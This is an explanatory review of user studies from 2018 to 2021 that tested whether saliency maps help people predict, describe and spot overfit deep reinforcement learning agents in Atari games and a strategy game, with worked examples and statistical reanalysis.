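# User studies of saliency maps for deep reinforcement learning agents

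## What a saliency map shows and what people are asked to do with it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and over many attempts learns to act in ways that earn more reward. When a neural network chooses the actions, this is called deep reinforcement learning. Much of the early work used old video games for the Atari 2600 console, which agents learned to play from the picture on the screen, sometimes better than people. Even the researchers who trained them usually didn't know which parts of the picture the agents relied on.

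A saliency map is a heatmap over the game screen, bright where the picture strongly influences the network's output and dark where it has little influence. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups of researchers showed such maps to people and measured whether the maps helped them predict the agent's behavior, describe it, or notice when the agent relied on the wrong cue. How much these experiments can establish depends on what the map's brightness values measure and on the exact task participants were given.

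### From a frame to an action

In the game Breakout, a paddle at the bottom of the screen bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The network receives a frame of the game as a grid of brightness values. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) used an 80 by 80 grid and a network that also carried a memory of earlier frames, since a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. The network outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each available action, such as "left", "stay" and "right". The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of them all. The agent's policy is the rule that leads from its input to these probabilities.

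Some agents use action values, also called Q-values, instead. The network estimates the total future reward that follows from taking each action in the current state, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The Greydanus agents output logits and an estimate of the future reward to expect from the current state if the agent keeps to its policy. Researchers call the part that produces the logits the actor and the part that produces the estimate the critic, though in these agents the two shared every layer except the last.

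### Gradients and blurs

Gradient saliency is the derivative of a network's output with respect to each pixel's brightness. It measures, for example, how fast the logit for "left" would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. The table of these derivatives is a Jacobian matrix, so the method is also called Jacobian saliency. The maps are exactly defined and take little compute. According to Greydanus and colleagues, this was the main way of visualising deep reinforcement learning agents before 2018, and the maps were generally poor. They explain that the derivative covers every possible change to the picture, including faint changes to scattered pixels that no game would produce. A network can be very sensitive to such changes, and a person looking at the resulting map can't tell what they mean.

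Perturbation saliency replaces the infinitesimal change with a visible one. It alters part of the picture, runs the network again, and records how far the output moves. The crudest alteration is to cover the region of interest with a grey square. This removes information but also adds four sharp edges, which may themselves change the output. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur, which removes detail while introducing little that is new.

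Their procedure starts with a blurred copy of the whole current frame. They then pick a location and mix the two pictures with a soft round mask: at the centre of the mask the mixture is the blurred copy, and within a few pixels it fades back into the original. If the location happens to be the ball, the ball smears out and its position becomes less certain. The network runs again on the altered frame, with the earlier frames left as they were. Write $z_a$ for the original logit of action $a$ and $z'_a$ for the logit after the blur. The saliency of the location is half the sum of the squared changes:

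$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a (z_a - z'_a)^2$$

To save computing time, Greydanus and colleagues did this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes about 256 extra runs of the network for one 80 by 80 frame. They enlarged the grid of scores to the size of the screen and laid it over the picture as colour. They also tried the formula on the probabilities instead of the logits, but kept the logits because they gave sharper maps.

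The critic has its own map, computed the same way except that the score is half the squared change in the value estimate. Greydanus and colleagues painted the actor's map blue and the critic's red, and the two often covered different things. In Space Invaders, where a ship shoots at rows of aliens, the blue patch settled on the next target while the red patch was still on an alien that the ship had just destroyed. The red patch reached the new target only when the shot was about to land. A viewer of the combined picture therefore has to distinguish what affects the next move from what affects the forecast of reward.

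Measuring saliency by blurring has some limits. Blurring a plain black patch leaves it unchanged, so an empty part of the screen scores about zero even if its emptiness matters a great deal to the agent. The blur also affects only the current frame, so a ball can score low while the network relies on its memory of where the ball was a moment ago. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) raises the deeper problem that a blur changes the pixels but not the state of the game. No state of Breakout produces a frame with one blurred patch, so the network is responding to a kind of image it never saw in training, and its response may not resemble what it would do if the ball were somewhere else.

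### A bright region that changes nothing

Suppose an agent has the three actions above, and its logits for the current frame are 2 for "left", 1 for "stay" and 0 for "right". Blurring the ball changes the logits to 1, 1.5 and 0. Blurring the score display at the top of the screen instead changes them to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic follows the Greydanus formula.

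| Picture | Logits (left, stay, right) | Probabilities | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | |
| Ball blurred | 1, 1.5, 0 | 0.33, 0.55, 0.12 | 0.625 |
| Score display blurred | 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.375 |

Blurring the ball changes the three logits by 1, 0.5 and 0. The squares of these changes add up to 1.25, and half of that gives a saliency of 0.625. The preferred action switches from "left" to "stay", so the bright spot on the ball marks something that matters to behaviour. Blurring the score display raises every logit by 0.5. The squares add up to 0.75 and the saliency is 0.375, so the display is more than half as bright as the ball. But blurring it doesn't change the action probabilities or how the agent plays, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and these stay the same when every logit rises equally.

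There is little reason to think such shifts are rare. Reward shapes an actor through its action probabilities, which don't change when every logit shifts by the same amount, so training does nothing to keep that shift steady from one frame to the next. A simple correction is to subtract the average change from each logit's change before squaring. The saliency of the score display would then drop to zero, and that of the ball only to 0.583.

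Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) make a related criticism in *Explain Your Move*, using a chess position. Removing the white queen lowers the expected reward of every move by roughly the same amount, so older perturbation methods mark the queen as salient, although it plays no part in the tactic behind the program's chosen move. Their score for chess counts only changes specific to the chosen move.

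A saliency map can also be faint in a region that affects the agent's choice of action. If an agent always plays its top action, and blurring a region changes its logits from 1.05, 1 and 0 to 1, 1.05 and 0, the agent switches from the first action to the second. Yet the region's saliency is only 0.0025. The saliency of the score display was 150 times higher, although blurring it did not change the action.

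### Methods in use

In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) calls saliency maps fashionable and lists 32 works that apply them to agents, from a literature search that ends in 2024. Ten of these works perturb the input. Seven use gradients, some through Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at an inner layer of an image network to combine that layer's outputs into a single map. The other 15 use attention mechanisms, which are modules inside the network that give some parts of the image more weight than others, and the map displays those weights. Another 13 works use SHAP, a general method that divides the credit for an output among the input features. Their applications include traffic lights and power grids, where a heatmap over a screen would make no sense. Saulières does not claim to have found every paper, so the proportions are approximate.

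Recent papers still use the older techniques. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's score back through the network layer by layer. It repeats its key results with gradients and with the Greydanus blur, because different methods can produce different maps of the same network. *ARB4WM* (2026) covers patches of the image in a simulated reaching task and records how much the agent's average action changes. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the gradient of the value estimate to select which pixels to keep during training, so no person needs to view the map.

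Researchers still use the methods tested in the user studies of 2018 to 2021, but findings about maps made by blurring parts of the image may not apply to maps of attention weights, which are produced differently. Evidence from user studies is also limited. Saulières counts 238 papers that are directly about explaining reinforcement learning agents, and 55 of them included a user study.

### What participants do

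Most user studies have asked participants to predict the agent's next action, which is easy to score because the correct answer is recorded. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) point out that the action may also be easy to guess. For example, someone who has played Breakout can predict without a saliency map that the paddle will move towards a falling ball. Gyevnar and Towers add that one action explains little about an agent that takes hundreds or thousands of them in pursuit of a goal.

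When participants see the map also matters. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked participants for a prediction before showing them the explanation, so a correct answer reflected what they had learned from earlier decisions. A study that shows the map with the frame tests more narrowly whether people can read that particular map.

Asking participants to describe the agent's strategy in their own words tests their mental model, the psychological term for a person's understanding of how something works. A description can contain things that no list of options would have offered, including mistakes. Marking it is harder, because researchers need to compare it with a true account of how the network works, which is still in doubt. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022)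 distinguishes local explanations, which concern single actions, from global ones, which describe the policy as a whole. A saliency map is local, so a participant who has to describe a strategy must piece it together from many maps, and will probably fill the gaps with ideas about how a person would play.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, addressed the lack of known correct answers by training separate agents on different reward functions for the same game and asking participants which goal a given agent was pursuing. The researchers had written the reward functions, so they knew the answer. However, an agent's reward function doesn't specify how the agent gets the reward, and a participant can name the goal correctly without knowing which parts of the screen drive the agent's moves.

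In other studies, people compare two agents and say which is better or which has the more robust strategy. This task comes closest to a decision someone might face before putting an agent to use. With only two candidates, however, random guessing is right half the time, and people can choose the right agent for a bad reason. A follow-up question about what each agent relies on helps to catch bad reasons. The task then becomes a search for a flaw, which researchers usually plant so that they know what there is to find. Success shows that maps can expose the kind of flaw that was planted. If the agent was made to rely on a conspicuous mark in one corner of the screen, a heatmap is very well suited to revealing it, and success is weaker evidence that maps would expose an agent that reacts to the right objects in the wrong way.

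Gyevnar and Towers also propose asking participants which change to the game would make the agent act differently. People tend to assume that a saliency map answers a similar question. Participants' response times are easy to record during any of these tasks, but Gyevnar and Towers consider them very noisy.

Finally, researchers can ask participants how satisfied they are with an explanation, or how well they think they understood it. These ratings are very common and easy to collect. They can show whether people would want to use a tool, but they are poor evidence that it works. In the study by Towers and colleagues, one kind of explanation was a video clip from a similar moment in the agent's training, and another was a sentence describing the agent's next action. Participants rated their understanding of the two almost equally, at 3.56 and 3.50 out of 5. However, they identified the agent's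 goal 53.0 per cent of the time with the clips and only 28.7 per cent with the sentences, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

### Usefulness and faithfulness

All of these tasks measure usefulness, or how much a map improves people's performance on a question about the agent. Faithfulness, or how well the map reflects what affects the agent's choice, is a separate property. Researchers can test it without participants by changing the game or the network and checking whether the map changes as it should.

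A saliency map can be accurate and still not help the person viewing it. A gradient map exactly measures a network's sensitivity to tiny changes, but people still struggle to read it. Puri and colleagues show a position in the board game Go where the Greydanus method highlights nearly every stone. Perhaps nearly every stone did affect the output, but a viewer learns almost nothing from that. Even a clear map helps only if people draw the right conclusion from it. Towers and colleagues argue that the features the network relies on for a given goal must match the ones the viewer thinks matter, and that where they differ, the map will consistently lead people to the wrong answer.

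A useful map can also be unfaithful. Suppose someone marks the ball by hand in every frame of Breakout, without consulting the network. Participants might well get better at predicting the paddle's movements, because the ball is a good guide to where any competent player will move it. If the agent had actually learned to follow another cue that usually moves with the ball, the map would hide this, and participants' scores would show no sign of it until the cue and the ball moved differently. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a toolkit for comparing explanation methods without human judges, is based partly on this concern. It warns that relying heavily on human evaluation can reward explanations for being persuasive.

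The way researchers describe a map to participants can widen the gap. Anderson and colleagues told theirs that saliency maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". This is easy for people without a technical background to understand, but it suggests much more than a perturbation score can support. When a person looks at something, we normally assume it has some bearing on what they do next. In the worked example, the map highlights the score display with a saliency of 0.375, even though the display has no bearing on what the agent does next.

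### How the studies compare people with and without maps

A score on any task means little without a comparison. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one version of the material, and the researchers compare groups. Anderson and colleagues divided 124 people without training in AI into four groups. One saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars (a bar chart that splits an action value into kinds of expected reward), one saw both, and a control group saw neither. People who answered without a map therefore could not be influenced by having seen one earlier. But people differ, so such a study needs many participants, and chance can put the stronger players in one group. Anderson and colleagues checked for this and found experienced strategy gamers spread evenly across the groups. However, they randomly assigned the explanation to each laboratory session instead of each person,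 and people had signed up for sessions based on when they were free, which makes differences between the groups slightly more likely.

Alternatively, each participant can work with every kind of explanation. Towers and colleagues showed 100 people four kinds in random order, so that practice and fatigue would not favour any one kind. They had no condition without an explanation, but the design still provides a fair baseline. Each of the 20 frames appeared with explanations from all four agents, so the frame alone gave no clue to the agent's goal, and someone who saw only the frame would average 25 per cent correct.

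A before-and-after design is the simplest to run. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two agents and asked questions, then showed the same videos with saliency maps added and asked again. Comparing each student's answers with their own earlier ones reduces the number of students needed. But other things changed between the rounds too. By the second round of questions, the students had watched the games twice and knew what they would be asked, and the sudden appearance of coloured patches strongly hinted at where the experimenter expected them to look. The survey did not include a second group that watched the plain videos twice, which could have separated the effect of the maps from the effect of another viewing.

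## Spotting an overfit agent in Breakout

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether saliency maps could expose an overfit agent, meaning one that scores well by relying on a cue that would not help it outside its training conditions. They built an overfit agent and a control agent that played just as well without the cue, and showed the 31 students videos of both.

### The hint pixels

Greydanus and colleagues started with a strong agent, which they called the expert, and added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame to mark its most probable action. There was one hint pixel per action, and only the one for the expert's action was lit. They then trained a new network to predict the expert's policy from the marked frames. The network could do this using the hint pixels, so it had little need to learn where the ball was.

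The control agent learned the same task, but its hint pixels had random values, so it had to rely on the ball, the paddle and the bricks. Both agents learned by copying the expert's moves, so neither was strictly a reinforcement learning agent, but the blur method works the same way on networks trained by either method.

Training stopped after three million frames, when every agent scored at or above the human baseline. The researchers could not tell overfit agents from control agents by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly differed in all three games they tried.

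Giving the control agent its own hint pixels was good design. Both videos showed the dots, so students could not identify the overfit agent by looking for them, and a saliency method that highlighted any small bright object would have highlighted the dots in both. However, Greydanus and colleagues report no run in which the overfit agent received random hints, which would have been an obvious check. A collapse in its score would have confirmed that it depended on the hints, while a smaller drop would have shown that it had also learned something about the game. It may well have, because its saliency map also highlighted the ball in some frames.

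### What the students answered

In both rounds, one of the multiple-choice questions asked which agent had the more robust strategy. The paper reports the answers as percentages, and with 31 students, each percentage matches only one whole number of students.

| More robust agent | Videos alone | Videos with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% (11 people) | 58.1% (18 people) |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% (15 people) | 25.8% (8 people) |
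| Can't tell | 16.1% (5 people) | 16.1% (5 people) |

Seven more people were right with the maps than without them. Students generally wrote that they had switched to the control agent after seeing that the other one attended mainly to "the green dots".

The students also answered a question about what visual information each agent primarily used. After the plain videos, 21 students (67.7 per cent) said that the overfit agent used the ball. After the videos with maps, 21 said that it used the hint pixels. At most ten could have given that answer before, so at least 11 learned it from the maps. For the control agent, the number who named the ball fell from 13 to 10. Greydanus and colleagues think this is because the maps showed that agent tracking the ball, the paddle and the bricks together, so no single answer was right.

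Although 21 people named the hint pixels, only 18 chose the control agent as the more robust. At least three students must have seen what the overfit agent was using without drawing the intended conclusion. Their answer is understandable, because the hint pixels were always there in the videos and the agent played well by following them. To see that this strategy was fragile, a student had to imagine a game without the hint pixels, and a saliency map of the current frame doesn't help with that.

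### How much seven people can show

Each student answered twice, so the right analysis compares each student's first and second answers. The paper gives only the totals, which don't show how many students switched in each direction. For example, the totals would be the same if seven students changed to the right answer and none changed away from it, or if nine changed to it and two changed away.

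McNemar's test is usual for this kind of data. It uses only the people who were right in one round and wrong in the other, counting "can't tell" as wrong. If the second round made no difference, these people should be equally likely to have switched in either direction. The exact p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. For seven switches in one direction and none in the other, it is 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 0.016.

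| Switched to the right answer | Switched away from it | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
| 18 | 11 | 0.26 |

Greydanus and colleagues reported no significance test, so the p-values are this report's own calculations from their percentages. The last row is the most extreme pattern that fits the totals. It is hard to believe because everyone who was right at first would have had to change their mind. The written comments suggest that the rows near the top of the table are more likely. Still, the result passes the conventional threshold of 0.05 only if no more than one person was misled, and the number misled can't be determined from the paper.

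A small p-value would show that the answers changed between the rounds, but not that the maps caused the change, because no group watched the plain videos twice. This matters more for the question about robustness than for the one about visual information. People who guessed the first time may guess differently the second time, and the 15 to 11 split between the two agents before the maps is close to what guessing would produce. A second look at the plain videos seems less likely to explain why 21 people named the hint pixels, when most had named the ball a few minutes earlier.

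All 31 students judged the same pair of agents, so adding more students would not have shown whether the result holds for other pairs. Ten pairs with three students each would have given more evidence about saliency maps in general, with about the same number of people. The overfit agent was Agent 1 and the control agent was Agent 2, and the paper does not mention swapping the order for some students.

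Finally, the hint pixels were about as easy a target as a saliency map could have. They sat at the top of the frame, away from the ball and the paddle, so a bright patch there had only one plausible meaning. They were also small and sharp, which suits a method that works by blurring, and they contained the whole answer, so removing them was bound to disturb the output of a network that relied on them. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review, says that saliency maps "uncover" overfitting in this experiment. That is a fair description for the students, but the researchers already knew where to look. The survey shows that people without special training can use a saliency map to spot a planted cue when the cue is conspicuous and they cannot detect its influence from the agent's play. The result is real but modest, and there appears to be no published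 replication with the same agents or others.

### An agent that could not see its own ship

A later study, also at Oregon State University, came closer to having the missing comparison group. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) asked 60 people without machine learning expertise to find a flawed agent in Space Invaders. The flawed agent never received the part of the screen that contained its own ship. After 160 million game steps of training, it scored almost as well as a normal agent.

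Participants saw a frame from the game beside a version redrawn so that the agent would supposedly choose a different action. To make these pictures, Olson and colleagues trained one network to compress a frame into a short code that left out whatever determined the agent's action, and a second network, the generator, to redraw the frame from this code and the agent's action probabilities. They then adjusted the agent's internal representation of the frame until another action became likely, and passed the new probabilities to the generator. The redrawn picture should differ from the original only in things that matter to the choice. In the pictures for the flawed agent, the ship was always in the same position as in the original frame.

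Participants also saw a heatmap between the two frames. It highlighted the differences in colour and was styled to look like the maps of Greydanus and colleagues, but its brightness showed where the frame had changed, not how far the network's output moved. When asked what had helped, the group with the redrawn frames most often answered "mostly highlights" (204 of 600 responses).

The other group of 30 saw real frames instead. For each original frame, the researchers searched 25 million recorded frames for the one with the most similar representation in the agent's network, among those where the agent took a different action. The procedure was otherwise much the same for both groups. Participants played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and said which one had a malfunction and what it could not see. They then worked through 20 sets of pictures, saw a chart of their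 responses, and answered the original questions again.

| Which agent has the malfunction? | Redrawn frames: before | Redrawn frames: after | Real frames: before | Real frames: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right agent | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Wrong agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Can't tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Nobody in the first group could name the specific flaw at the start, but 18 could at the end. In the second group, 5 could, only slightly more than the one in eight expected from guessing both the agent and the flaw.

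This is stronger evidence than the Breakout survey provides. Both groups had the same practice and saw the same chart, but only one improved, so practice alone cannot explain the improvement. The missing pairs also matter less here, because the same arithmetic as before gives a p-value between 0.002 and 0.021 for the first group, regardless of which participants switched.

Olson and colleagues misstate the second group's result in one place, where they write that participants identified the flawed agent significantly more often with either kind of explanation, and give p = 0.0009 for the real frames. Their table shows that correct identifications fell from 19 to 14, and they discuss that fall a page later. A chi-squared test that uses the earlier counts as the expected counts reproduces the p-value almost exactly. This test detects a change in any direction, and about nine-tenths of the test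 statistic comes from "can't tell" answers rising from 2 to 7, so the p-value reflects people becoming less sure rather than more accurate. All 60 participants still said the explanation was useful. That is a good reason to be wary of *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), where over 89 per cent of 63 people called a new kind of saliency map helpful, but no one was asked to find anything with it.

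No group in the Space Invaders study saw a saliency map, so the study doesn't show whether redrawn frames work better than saliency maps. The two agents also had different flaws, which would probably matter. The overfit Breakout agent used something it shouldn't have, and its map had a bright patch in an odd place. The Space Invaders agent's network never received the ship as input, so blurring the ship could not affect it, and a perturbation map would be dark there. Viewers would have to notice that this patch never lit up, which is hard because normal agents' maps have plenty of dark patches too.

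### Useful pictures with the wrong action

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, fed the redrawn frames back to the same two Space Invaders agents to test whether the frames produced the intended actions. With six actions to choose from, the normal agent chose the intended one 18 per cent of the time and the flawed agent 17 per cent. With frames from the researchers' own method, the rates were 70 and 53 per cent. The agents' input normally holds four successive frames, but the researchers filled it with four copies of one frame, so nothing appeared to move. This may have lowered the rates for both methods.

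Most of the pictures that helped 27 of 30 people find the flawed agent probably misrepresented what the agent would do. Huber and colleagues suggest that they worked anyway because the method was good at leaving unchanged whatever had no influence on the agent. The ship therefore stayed in the same place in picture after picture, and participants only needed to notice that. This is an unusually clear case of explanations being useful without being very faithful. The pictures would have been a poor guide to almost any other question, such as which way the ship would go if one of the aliens disappeared.

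Huber and colleagues also ran a study with Pac-Man agents and a control group that saw no altered frames. The altered frames helped people identify which object mattered most to an agent's strategy, but did not help them choose the better agent for a given task. Similarly, some of the students spotted the hint pixels an agent relied on but did not choose the control agent.

### Planted flaws and flaws that arise by themselves

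Other studies have planted flaws. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) overrode an agent's decisions at ten chosen moments in each task and asked people to report the abnormal ones. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) joined two driving policies and asked people to find the event that triggered the switch between them. In both studies, the researchers could mark every answer as right or wrong.

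A drawback of this design is that the researchers choose the flaw, and not at random. Olson and colleagues report that they first tried hiding half the screen, but the agent then played only in the half it could see. Hiding the bullets made it shelter under the barriers for most of the game. Hiding the barriers did no harm, because the agent learned where they were, and without the enemies they could not train a good agent. They therefore hid the ship. As a result, the study tested a flaw that people could not see in the agent's play, which is the case where an explanation can help most.

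Participants in such studies also know there is something to find. In the Space Invaders study, they knew that one agent had a faulty sensor, and they chose the missing object from a list of four. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested how much this knowledge matters, using image classifiers instead of agents. They trained dog-breed classifiers to rely on a planted mark, then asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned only some of the participants about possible false cues.

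Without any explanation, the median rating for the flawed model was 4. When participants saw gradient saliency maps, smoothed by averaging over noisy copies of the image, the median was 3, whether or not they knew about the cues. The maps made participants more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only when participants knew about the cues and saw scores from a method that tests a model for a named concept. In separate tests without participants, Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps often highlighted a planted tag even in models that did not rely on it. The random hint pixels in Breakout checked for this error, and the blur method seems to have passed.

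*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues. Its evidence is a score for comparing the methods, which doesn't show whether a person would notice what a method detected. A saliency map can also only highlight what is in the frame, so if the students had watched the overfit agent play a game without hint pixels, the map could not have highlighted those pixels.

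Saliency maps have also revealed flaws that nobody planted, but to researchers rather than study participants. Greydanus and colleagues examined several agents that had never learned to play well. In Ms. Pac-Man, their half-trained agents seemed to track the corridors and ignore the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward, and they found no penalty for being caught by a ghost. In the racing game Enduro, the map highlighted the distant mountains instead of the car ahead. Both diagnoses are plausible, and the first led to a checkable fact about the game. But unlike the overfit Breakout agent, these agents had low scores that already showed something was wrong.

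The strong Pong agent studied by Greydanus and colleagues is a closer parallel. It beat the built-in opponent over 95 per cent of the time, and as the ball approached, its saliency map highlighted little besides its own paddle. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise routine against one predictable opponent and was therefore overfit. They did not test this by changing the opponent, and Atrey and colleagues later included this interpretation in their survey of claims based on saliency maps. According to Beylier and colleagues, studies still typically make maps of a single agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye.

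Readable decision rules, rather than saliency maps, exposed a misleading correlation in Pong. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents whose final decision is a tree of rules about objects, such as the distance between two paddles. One tree seemed to position the agent's paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of its paddle and the ball have a correlation above 0.99, and its paddle is a steadier guide because the ball flickers on the screen.

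Delfosse and colleagues then took ordinary deep networks trained on standard Pong and made the opponent invisible, though it still played. The scores fell to the level of random play. The networks' saliency maps had marked the ball and both paddles as important. The maps weren't plainly wrong, since the opponent's paddle did matter to the networks, but they would have looked sensible to a viewer because a good player would watch the same objects. The hint pixels were recognizable as a false cue because they lay outside the game, whereas the opponent's paddle is part of it, and the maps didn't show that the agent would fail without seeing it.

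One weakness of the test is that the networks had never seen a frame without an opponent, so the unfamiliar picture may explain part of the collapse. The decision tree is good evidence about the agent that used it but weaker evidence about the deep networks. Still, the agents depended on a visible opponent far more than the game requires. When Delfosse and colleagues retrained a rule-based agent without the opponent among the objects it could use, the agent played both versions of the game.

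That work had no participants. There also appears to be no study in which people used saliency maps to find a flaw that they didn't know about and that nobody had planted. The Pong agents would suit such a study well, because hiding the opponent gives researchers a known correct answer, which they usually lack for unplanted flaws. There are reasons to expect less success than in Breakout, but for now that is a guess. *ACTER* (2024) offers a hint, though it tested a related method that showed people which earlier actions could have prevented an agent's failure. This did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failure better than explanations that left out the alternative action. The students in the Breakout survey only had to notice some dots, whereas the *ACTER* task required reasoning over long chains of events.

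## Describing and predicting an agent in a strategy game

Anderson and colleagues asked participants to predict an agent's decisions in a small strategy game, one after another, and then to describe in their own words how it made its decisions. This was harder than the Breakout survey, in which students could do well by noticing a patch of colour in an odd place. The 124 participants in the strategy-game study were students at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) later analysed the same data more fully.

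### A game with four targets

The researchers built their own game because commercial strategy games offer an enormous number of possible actions, and viewers easily miss the important ones. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. Forts, cities, towns and other tanks surround it, black for enemies and white for friends. At each decision, the agent must attack one quadrant. It gains points when enemies lose health and loses points when it or its friends do. After destroying something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health. The game ends when its tank is destroyed. Participants followed 14 decisions over four games.

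The agent makes the attack with the highest action value. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024), which reanalysed the participants' predictions, reports that the four values at the first decision were 31, −28, −284 and −313. These values show how much the agent preferred one attack to another, but not why.

The reward bars split each value into six kinds of expected reward: damage to enemy forts, destruction of enemy forts, the same two for friendly forts, and the same two for towns and cities. A separate small network estimated each kind, and the agent added up the results:

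$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the game, $a$ is an attack and $c$ is a kind of reward. With four attacks and six kinds of reward, the chart had 24 bars. In an invented example, an attack on a big fort has bars of +70 for enemy damage and −40 for friendly damage, while an attack on a small fort has bars of +45 and −35. The totals are 30 and 10, so the agent attacks the big fort. A viewer can see that the extra enemy damage outweighs the slightly greater expected friendly damage.

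The bars are faithful in the sense that they add up to the number that determines the attack. But they don't show which objects on the map produced the estimates, and the saliency maps were meant to show this.

### Five saliency maps

Anderson and colleagues altered one property of one object at a time, rather than blurring patches of the screen, and measured how much the network's estimate changed. They made a separate map for each property.

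| Map | Change made to an object |
|---|---|
| Health | Raise or lower its health by 30 per cent, and keep the larger effect |
| Tank | Remove the tank |
| Friend or enemy | Switch its side |
| Size | Turn big into small, or small into big |
| City or fort | Turn a city into a fort, or a fort into a city |

For an object $u$, the saliency is the absolute change in the estimate:

$$\Delta_u = |Q_c(s'_u,a) - Q_c(s,a)|$$

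where $s'_u$ is the state with that object altered. The map colours the object on a scale from black through red and yellow to white.

This method largely avoids Atrey and colleagues' objection to blurring. Replacing a big fort with a small one produces a state that could occur in a real game, so the network's response is easier to interpret. Unlike blur maps, which show only location, these maps also show which property mattered.

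But the absolute value removes the direction of the effect. A bright health map shows that an object's health affects the estimate, but not whether the agent prefers strong targets or weak ones. Each map also covers the value of only one attack, so an object can be bright without affecting which attack the agent chooses, like the score display in the worked example.

Viewers also could not judge from the colours whether size mattered more than health, although they could compare objects within a map. The researchers had divided each map by the largest value that its type had reached in 16,855 games. If, for example, the health map had once reached 100 points and the size map only 10, a change of 10 points would look white on the size map and nearly black on the health map.

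### Predicting before the explanation appears

The control and saliency groups had 31 people each, the reward group had 32, and the combined group, which saw both explanations, had 30. After a 20-minute tutorial with three practice decisions, everyone worked through the same 14 decisions. For each one, participants first saw only the game map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, and wrote down why. After answering, they saw what the agent did and any explanation their group received.

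To benefit from the saliency maps, participants had to learn something general from earlier maps, such as "health matters", and apply it to a new arrangement of objects. A poor result would therefore not show that people can't understand a saliency map while looking at it.

The groups also answered different questions after each decision. The saliency group had to say which map was most important and why, the reward group did the same for the bars, and the combined group did both. The control group had no equivalent question. Any benefit from the explanations could therefore come partly from having to think about the agent's reasons, and some of the combined group's extra work came from writing two answers.

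### Scoring the descriptions

After the last decision, participants described the steps in the agent's approach. Anderson and colleagues marked the answers against four ideas that the agent's designers considered basic: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies and not friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. Participants earned 25 points for each idea and 5 or 10 extra for finer observations, while mistakes lost them up to 15. Two researchers separately marked a fifth of the material and agreed 90.2 per cent of the time. One of them then marked the rest.

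| Comparison | People | F | p | Approximate standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 30 and 31 | F(1,59) = 8.37 | 0.005 | 0.75 |
| All who saw reward bars against the rest | 62 and 62 | F(1,122) = 6.45 | 0.012 | 0.46 |
| All who saw saliency maps against the rest | 61 and 63 | F(1,122) = 3.00 | 0.086 | 0.31 |

F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. The last column gives the gap between the groups in standard deviations of individual scores. Neither paper reports this figure, which is a rough conversion from the published F values using 2 × √(F/d), where d is the number of people minus two. For the first row, the published variances also imply a gap of about 23 points, a large difference on a scale where the basic ideas add up to 100.

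The evidence for saliency maps is much weaker than the evidence for reward bars. The 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.31 runs from about −0.04 to 0.67, so the maps may have had no effect or helped a good deal. Anderson and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. The first two results would still be significant if they had divided the 0.05 threshold by three, but the saliency result is not significant even at 0.05.

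The three rows are also not independent, because the combined group is on the favourable side of every comparison. With groups of equal size, the gap for reward bars and the gap for saliency maps must add up to the gap between both and neither, apart from small differences in scaling. The table therefore can't show whether the explanations reinforced each other. Both papers report that a significant improvement over the control group required the combination. That is true of the tests, but it doesn't mean that the two explanations together did more than the sum of their separate effects. Establishing that would require testing whether the benefit of one explanation depended on having the other, and neither paper reports such a test.

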